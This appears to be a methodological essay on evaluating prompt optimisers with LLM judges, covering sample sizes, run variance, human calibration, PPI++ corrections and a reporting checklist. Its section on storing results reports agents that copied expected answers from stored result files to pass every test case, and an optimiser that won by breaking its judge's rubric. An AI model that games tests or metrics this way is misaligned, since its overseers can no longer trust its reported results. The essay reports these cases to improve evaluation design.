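*Beyond the Answer* (Pandey, Ye and Li, 2026) used a simplified version of GEPA to optimise two prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, one for algebra proofs that a program checks and one for graduate-level science questions. The optimised prompts raised DeepSeek's algebra score from 91.7% to 100% and its science score from 88.9% to 94.4%. They changed neither score on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where a handwritten prompt did slightly better on both tasks. GPT-5.4-mini, however, gained 11.1 points on algebra.

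Pandey and colleagues conclude that the gains do not reliably transfer. Their evidence is thin, because every published score is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that each task had only 36 problems. If so, DeepSeek's own gains were three problems on one task and two on the other, and the handwritten prompt led on Claude by one problem per task.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a larger test that supports the same conclusion, with eleven models and 400 questions about whether one text follows from another. Prompts optimised for one model lowered the others' accuracy by 1.4% on average and left about 90% of individual answers unchanged.

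Agrawal and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Prompts that GEPA optimised on the small model Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by an average of 9.0 points over six benchmarks. Prompts that MIPROv2 optimised directly on GPT-4.1-mini raised them by only 5.6. About half of GEPA's total gain came from HotpotQA. In the chess study, 31 of 49 transfers between models raised accuracy and 16 lowered it. The prompt that helped Flash Lite most made five of the seven other models worse.

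Transfer therefore depends on the prompt and on both models. If a study changes the task model and the judge together, readers can't tell which one changed the ranking. The same problem arises when researchers search with a strong model and then run the finished prompt on a cheap one.

### The optimiser model or the judge

The same model often writes the prompts and judges the outputs, so upgrading to a newer one changes both roles at once. Singhal and colleagues separated these roles on the 148 tasks of IFEval-Hard, with GPT-4o as the task model throughout. The table shows the share of tasks on which the final prompt passed a program's checks in all 20 runs.

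| | GPT-4o writes prompts | GPT-5 writes prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judges | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 judges | 74.3% | 83.8% |

Upgrading the optimiser model to GPT-5 adds 11.5 points, or 9.5 if the preference judge already uses GPT-5. Upgrading the judge adds 6.1 points, or 4.1 if the optimiser already uses GPT-5. Upgrading both adds 15.6 points, and crediting all of that to the judge would greatly overstate its contribution.

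Singhal and colleagues advise spending a limited budget on the optimiser model first, but the data only partly support this. The two single upgrades differ by 5.4 points, or eight tasks. If their results disagree on a fifth of the tasks, this difference is about 1.5 standard errors. The 11.5-point gain from a better optimiser model is less likely to be due to chance, at roughly three standard errors.

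The judge may also matter more on other tasks than in this experiment. Here, the program's checks choose the final prompt after the search, so a poor judge cannot discard a good candidate at that stage. The explicit requirements also make judging easier. In a separate test, PrefPO's judge identified the better prompt (or a tie) 82% of the time on IFEval-Hard, but about 50% of the time on the ambiguous-pronoun task when it was not given the expected answers.

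### How many questions a comparison needs

Even with identical set-ups, a small test set can put the wrong method first. The number of questions needed depends on the size of the gap and on how often the methods get different results. Suppose both methods answer the same questions, exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of these, and the true gap is $\delta$. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula that in this case becomes

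$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

Suppose only A is right on 12% of questions and only B is right on 8%. Then the share of disagreements $d$ is 0.20 and the gap $\delta$ is 0.04, so the comparison needs about 970 questions. With the same share of disagreements, a 2-point gap would need about 3,900 questions, and PrefPO's 0.2-point lead over MIPROv2 would need nearly 400,000.

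Testing both methods on the same questions saves a lot of work. With separate sets, each would need about 2,100 questions to detect a difference between 70% and 66% accuracy. Power calculators often assume separate sets, and it is easy to make mistakes when adapting their output. In one of Kotawala's examples, a common shortcut with three standard tools gives 515 questions, when the correct number is 1,028.

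If a lenient judge shrinks the 4-point gap to 3 points and the share of disagreements stays at 20%, the number of questions needed rises from 970 to about 1,700.

### Why more questions cannot replace repeated runs

A large test set gives precise scores for the two prompts being compared, but it doesn't show what the optimisers would produce if they ran again. A claim that one optimiser is better than another also covers those other runs.

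If a method's true score varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each method runs $R$ times on the same $N$ test questions, the variance of the measured gap is approximately

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{d-\delta^2}{N}.$$

More questions shrink only the second term. With $\sigma$ at 2 points and the same 4-point gap as before, the formula gives:

| Runs per method | Questions | Standard error of the gap | Chance of detecting the gap |
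|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 3.2 points | 24% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 2.8 points | 29% |
| 5 | 970 | 1.9 points | 55% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1.3 points | 85% |

These figures assume that the researcher knows how much runs vary. A researcher with one run per method doesn't know this, and a test that accounts only for variation between questions will overstate how certain the result is. If the two optimisers were equally good, a researcher using such a test would wrongly conclude that one was better 38% of the time with 970 questions and 92% with 100,000. The two prompts really would differ in quality, but the next pair of runs might reverse which optimiser produced the better one.

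How much runs vary depends on the task and the method. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compares optimisers over three runs, with the same optimiser model, starting prompt and limit of 250 calls. On HotpotQA with Gemma 4 31B as task model, GEPA gained 3.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9 between runs. By contrast, *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) found that the scores of MIPROv2 and SIMBA varied by less than 2% in most settings. Part of any such variation comes from the task model, whose answers can change even when the prompt is fixed.

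A single run may not show whether optimisation helped. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers three times on each of four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the unoptimised prompt. On one task, though, all six optimisers improved the average score, by up to 6.8 points. That task required a structured format that Haiku could produce but didn't use by default.

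Reporting the spread makes it easier to recognise a tie. *ESPO* (2026) compares its method with GEPA over three runs on seven benchmarks. Its average lead of 3.8 points is larger than either method's standard deviation. Its leads of 0.8 points on HotpotQA and 1.3 on PUPA are not, and it reports both as ties. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so comparing a lead with the standard deviation is a useful warning rather than a formal test.

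### Isolating the judge

When two judges score the same stored answers, neither the search nor the task model can explain a change in the ranking. The change may still be noise, particularly if the gap is small under both judges. The useful quantity is $\Delta_J - \Delta_K$, the difference between the gap under judge $J$ and the gap under judge $K$.

Suppose judge $J$ puts A ahead by 2 points over 500 questions and judge $K$ puts B ahead by 1, so the gap changes by 3 points. The experimenter can calculate this change for each question and see how much it varies. If its standard deviation is 40 points, the standard error of the average is 1.8, and the apparent reversal is only 1.7 standard errors from no change. Having each judge score the answers twice would also show how much of the change comes from inconsistent marking.

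Testing the optimisation judge takes more work, because both optimisers have to run several times with each judge. With five runs in each of the four combinations and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the change in the gap has a standard error of 1.8 points from run variation alone. These twenty runs would reliably detect only a large effect, and the law-exam study had one run per condition.

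## Checking the judge against people and reporting the result

When two judges rank the same stored answers differently, you can't tell from their scores which ranking is right. For legal opinions or creative writing, the only outside standard is usually human judgement. People are too slow to mark every answer, but they can mark enough to measure how the judge errs on each method's outputs.

A careful comparison has six steps. The costs below are for two prompt optimisers, with five runs of each and 1,200 test questions per run, which makes 12,000 answers.

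1. **Keep the evaluation judge out of the search.** It should neither guide the optimiser nor choose the final prompt. This requires access to a second model, and it denies the methods credit for exploiting mistakes that only the optimisation judge makes. Mistakes that both judges make still get through.
2. **Store every method's outputs.** The files take up less than 100 megabytes, and every judge can then score the same answers.
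3. **Re-score the answers with judges from other families.** Each extra judge needs 12,000 calls for pointwise marks. The new scores show whether the winner depends on the judge, as they did for PDO and SPO, but all the judges could still be wrong.
4. **Have people label a blinded sample from each method.** Labelling both methods' answers to 200 questions takes about 33 hours at five minutes an answer. This is the most expensive step, and the only one that can reveal an error common to all the judges.
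5. **Correct the scores.** This takes a short calculation for each method. It removes the bias that the labels reveal, but makes the result less precise.
6. **Report intervals and disagreements.** This takes perhaps half a page, and it lets readers see how easily the result could change.

### What to store, and where

The stored record should include the judge's raw replies as well as its scores. Wahi's field report describes an early version of a system in which an optimiser rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its 1–5 ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software silently entered a 3 each time. Because 3 was close to the typical reference rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. Counting unreadable replies would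 have exposed the problem immediately.

Stored results also need to be kept where the task model can't read them. Some of Wahi's agents found files of earlier results, copied the expected answers from them, and passed all 47 contract-analysis cases. With the files removed, the pass rate was 68.1%. A faulty case revealed the copying, because its expected answer treated an ordinary full stop as a fatal compliance violation, which no agent would do if it had actually analysed the contract. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each test set, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

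### How many papers check their judge

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveys 3,334 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. In its current version, 679 of those papers use a judge, and 254 of the 679 (37.4%) compare it with human judgements. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite the survey when they write that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies that use a judge validate it against people. However, the 254 papers are 7.6% of all those surveyed, most of which don't use a judge.

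The true figure is therefore much higher than 8%, though more than 60% of papers that rely on a judge don't report checking it. A language model extracted these counts, and people who read 90 of the papers agreed with it 88.9% of the time on whether a paper had validated its judge.

Many of the missing checks would have needed no new data. Another 179 papers had both judge scores and human ratings but never explicitly compared them, and in 76.3% of these the judge and the people had used at least one of the same criteria.

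A judge that agrees with people on one criterion may not agree with them on others. In a subset of 70 papers, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found moderately high correlations between judges and people on overall quality, but median correlations of about 0.4 or lower on fluency and coherence. A paper that claims a prompt makes answers more coherent should therefore test its judge on coherence. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which compared models with people on 20 language tasks, also recommends validating a judge against human labels for the specific task.

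### Labelling the sample

The sample should be random and use the same questions for both methods. Labelling only the answers the judges disagree on would make the evaluation judge look worse than it is. Extra labels on disputed answers can help explain a disagreement, but they should not be used in the correction. PDO's human check had a similar limitation because the researchers chose its questions based on the judge's marks.

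Raters shouldn't know which method produced an answer or how the judge rated it. Length and formatting may still reveal the method, but removing those differences would change what people are rating. For pairwise judging, raters can compare the two answers side by side in random order, which requires one decision per question instead of two.

Human labels have errors too. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers that had people evaluate long generated texts. Only about half included the guidelines that raters followed or justified the qualities they rated, and very few calculated how many labels they needed. The researchers' own annotators answered yes/no questions about what a paper reported, which is easier than judging a legal argument. After training, they matched the lead researchers on 81% of the questions, a kappa of only 0.51.

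At least two people should therefore label some of the answers independently, so the paper can report how often they agree. If the raters share a preference for long answers, the correction will shift the scores in favour of long answers. At the £9.95 an hour that Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid people to rate short sentences, 400 labels would cost about £330, or £660 with two raters for each answer. Qualified lawyers would cost far more.

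### Correcting the pass rates

For a pass/fail judge, the labels give a sensitivity and a specificity for each method. Collecting the terms in the earlier formula for the observed pass rate gives

$$\text{observed} = p\,(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) + (1 - \text{specificity}),$$

and solving for $p$ gives the true pass rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

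The table applies this to the earlier example of a reversed ranking, in which A was truly better and the judge's sensitivity was 0.95 on both methods. It first uses each method's own specificity, then the average of the two specificities.

| | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 0.725 | 0.729 | B |
| Corrected with specificities of 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.660 | A |
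| Corrected with a pooled specificity of 0.75 | 0.679 | 0.684 | B |

The pooled correction could not have changed which method scored higher. It uses the same error rates for every method, so it only divides the observed gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which widens the gap and keeps its direction. The judge therefore has to be calibrated separately for each method.

Fiedler's biology comparison shows the harm sharing can do. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table gives the estimated gap in points under two judges, with 95% intervals. A negative number means Qwen is estimated to be more accurate.

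| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Using shared rates roughly doubled or tripled an error that was already in the wrong direction. Using separate rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful because both judges could barely distinguish Gemma 3's good answers from its bad ones. Only PPI++, explained below, identified the right winner, but it overstated the lead.

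Fiedler suggests calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each method and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference rules out shared rates, but shared rates can still mislead when the interval includes zero. In the example above, the values are 0.75 for A and 0.65 for B. With 200 labels per method, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.08, so about three times in four the interval would include zero and the test would miss a difference large enough to reverse the winner. In Fiedler's mathematics results, the intervals included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction put Qwen clearly ahead when the two models were practically tied.

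### How certain the corrected result is

A corrected score inherits uncertainty from both the judged answers and the human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives an interval that includes both. Let $o$ be the observed rate on $n$ answers, and suppose that people labelled $m_1$ good answers and $m_0$ bad ones. Writing Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

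$$\frac{1}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}\left[\frac{o(1-o)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\,\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}\right].$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side. The published version also adjusts slightly for small samples. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term. A weak judge widens the interval because the factor in front rises from 1.8 when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 0.75 to 11 when it is 0.3.

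The paper tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration. The method reduced the bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is far too wide to tell two good prompts apart.

Ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels can be better. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the formula can beat human labels alone, even with unlimited judged answers. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

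The formula wastes information, because it uses the labels only to estimate error rates and ignores what they directly show about each method's pass rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids this. It is the earlier correction that adjusts a judge's average by its error on a labelled sample. For the gap between two methods that answer the same questions, it becomes

$$\hat{\Delta} = H + \lambda\,(J_{\text{other}} - J_{\text{labelled}}).$$

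Here $H$ is the gap measured from human labels, $J_{\text{labelled}}$ is the judge's gap on the same answers, and $J_{\text{other}}$ is its gap on the questions without human labels. If the judge's gap is smaller on the labelled questions than on the others, the labelled sample probably understates the gap, so the estimate moves up by an amount that depends on the weight $\lambda$. A weight of 1 gives the earlier correction, while PPI++ uses the value that minimises the estimate's variance. If the judge's verdicts barely predict the human labels, that value is near 0 and the estimate stays close to the human result.

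The next table applies these methods to the example, where A is truly 4 points better. People label both methods' answers to 200 questions, and the judge scores those answers and the answers to 1,000 other questions. On 20% of questions, exactly one method is right. The judge's errors on the two answers to a question are assumed to be independent.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error | 95% margin |
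|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, all 1,200 questions | −0.4 | 1.5 | ±3.0 |
| People alone, 200 questions | +4.0 | 3.1 | ±6.2 |
| Formula, separate error rates | +4.0 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |
| PPI++ | +4.0 | 2.7 | ±5.2 |

The uncorrected judge gives the most precise answer, but it is the only method whose answer is wrong. PPI++ does best among the methods that are right on average, but 200 labelled questions are still too few to establish a 4-point lead. An 80% chance of detecting that lead would take about 970 labelled questions with people alone, or 640 with PPI++ and unlimited judged answers, so using the judge reduces the labelling by about a third.

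*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* still prefers the formula because, unlike PPI, it remains valid when the labelled set has a different share of good answers from the test set. This helps someone who wants to reuse old labels, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and a new prompt can change them. A fresh random sample of each method's outputs meets PPI's requirement without that assumption, so PPI++ is better for comparing prompts. It also works with marks from 1 to 5, to which the pass/fail formula doesn't directly apply.

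Fiedler calculates intervals by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. In a paired comparison, each resample should keep both methods' answers to a question together. A claim about the optimisers must also account for variation between runs, which the margins above leave out. Software for these statistics includes evalstats, which is intended for small samples and is described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

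### Panels of judges

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single judge with a panel of smaller, more varied models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that the panel agreed better with people, showed less self-preference and cost much less. Averaging several models' ratings also helped in their own tests.

A panel of judges helps more when its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each misjudge 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, the majority verdict is wrong on 10.4% of answers. If instead the same 10% of answers mislead all three judges, and the rest of their errors are independent, the majority verdict is wrong on 13.1%. Adding more judges who are misled by those same answers cannot bring the rate below 10%.

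Judges from different developers can also err in the same direction. Both of Fiedler's judges picked the wrong winner in biology, and averaging them would have picked the same wrong winner while making it look better supported. Family preference can't explain this result, since the Gemma judge marked down a Gemma model. This is only one pair of judges and one pair of models, but it fits Zhou's finding that judges from different families accept many of the same wrong answers.

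Researchers can apply the correction to a panel as if it were one judge, by taking the majority verdict and measuring its sensitivity and specificity on each method. They should still publish each member's result, because the combined result hides disagreement. They also need to choose the panel before they see the scores, or they could keep changing its members until their preferred method wins.

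Disagreement between judges can help people choose which verdicts to check. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's accuracy task, changing only the judge model altered 4.1% of verdicts overall but 36.5% on the 47 most ambiguous questions. Reading a few dozen of the disputed answers may reveal an unclear rubric or a faulty reference answer.

### Tuning the judge's own prompt

A judge also works from a prompt, which researchers can improve using human labels. Labels used for this can't then give an unbiased measure of the judge's errors, so the correction needs a separate set of labels.

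Wahi's report shows how misleading a judge's agreement with reference scores can be on the examples used to tune its prompt. The judge rated the quality of 54 code directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi tuned its prompt on 15 of them. The tuned judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of those 15, but on only 51.9% of all 54. That works out to 12 of the 15 and 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Part of the drop may come from a difference in the reference scores rather than from overfitting. Senior engineers scored the 15 tuning directories, but a language model that Wahi calibrated to the engineers' scores produced the reference scores for the other 39. The judge might agree less with that model than with people. Scoring the 39 by hand would separate the two explanations.

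Wahi also tried six versions of the judge's prompt on all 54 directories:

| Version | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| Four revisions of the rubric and instructions | 42.6% to 46.3% | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

The four revisions tightened the definitions, capped the scores for certain defects and added verification steps. None raised exact agreement above the original's. The last version kept the rubric's wording but made the judge write its reasons before giving a score, because a judge that gives the score first may produce reasons just to justify it.

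The gain over the original rubric is 5.6 points, or three directories. Wahi reports a rise from 42.6% to 51.9%, but 42.6% was the score of the worst revision. Asking for reasons first takes little effort and is worth trying, but three directories out of 54, most with labels from a model, are weak evidence for a general rule.

A well-tuned judge can also stop agreeing with people when the answers it scores change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this judge drift. They ran judges on streams of 500 turns from online-shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Prompt optimisers, including GEPA and SIMBA, periodically rewrote the judge's prompt using the human ratings seen so far. After item 214, the mix of good and bad conversations changed abruptly.

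In one set-up, a simple optimiser rewrote the rubric for GPT-5.4 nano, on streams that moved from low ratings to high ones. Before the ratings shifted, the judge's average error was 54% lower than with the original prompt. Just after the shift, it was 8% higher, and after further tuning it was 32% lower. All twelve set-ups tested ended up better than the original prompt, but most didn't regain their earlier advantage.

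The best optimiser also depended on the judge. Of 23 configurations, only two gave an efficient balance of error and cost for both GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4. Each condition had only three sampled streams. The judges also received accurate human ratings immediately, which real users rarely provide, so the recovery may be slower in practice.

Prompt optimisation could cause a similar drift, because it changes the answers the judge scores. A judge tuned on the original prompt's answers may have different error rates on the longer or more uniform answers of an optimised prompt. Researchers should settle on the judge's prompt before the final comparison and measure the judge's errors on the final outputs. If they later revise the judge's prompt, they need to re-score every method's answers.

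### A reporting checklist

Fiedler's checklist for judged results includes naming the correction, describing the calibration, explaining what the intervals cover and weakening the claim when the judge performs poorly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also includes the question of whether a model scored other models' outputs or annotated ordinary text. The list below adapts these ideas to prompt optimisers. The filled-in entries are invented, but close to the running example.

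| Item to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Role and version of each model | Task model T, optimiser model W, optimisation judge J1, evaluation judge J2, each from a different developer |
| Judge's instructions | Full prompt published; pass/fail; reasons before verdict; no reference answer; prompt fixed before the test |
| Search | Five runs per method, with equal limits on calls and tokens; J2 played no part in the search or selection |
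| Stored data | All answers and raw judge replies; 3 of 12,000 replies unreadable, and repeated |
| Uncorrected result | On 1,000 questions without human labels, J2 passes 72.5% for A and 72.9% for B |
| Other judges | J3 puts A ahead by 1.8 points, J4 by 2.6 |
| Length of answers | Median of 310 words for A and 420 for B |
| Human labels | 200 random questions, one answer per method from a random run; two blinded raters, who agreed on 86% of answers; a third settled the rest |
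| Human result | 141 of A's answers good (70.5%) and 131 of B's (65.5%) |
| J2's sensitivity | A: 134 of 141 (95.0%); B: 124 of 131 (94.7%) |
| J2's specificity | A: 48 of 59 (81.4%); B: 49 of 69 (71.0%) |
| Corrected gap | A ahead by 4.6 points with PPI++; 95% interval −1.2 to 10.4, covering questions, labels and runs |
| Claim | A is probably better, but the data don't rule out a tie or a small lead for B |

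People put A ahead by 5.0 points. On the same answers, J2 passes 145 of A's and 144 of B's, a lead of 0.5 points for A, while on the other questions it puts B ahead by 0.4. With a weight of about 0.41, the corrected gap is 5.0 + 0.41 × (−0.4 − 0.5) = 4.6 points. The interval is slightly wider than in the earlier table because it includes variation between runs, with an assumed standard deviation of 2 points for each method's score. The researchers would need more labels and more runs to claim a clear win for A.
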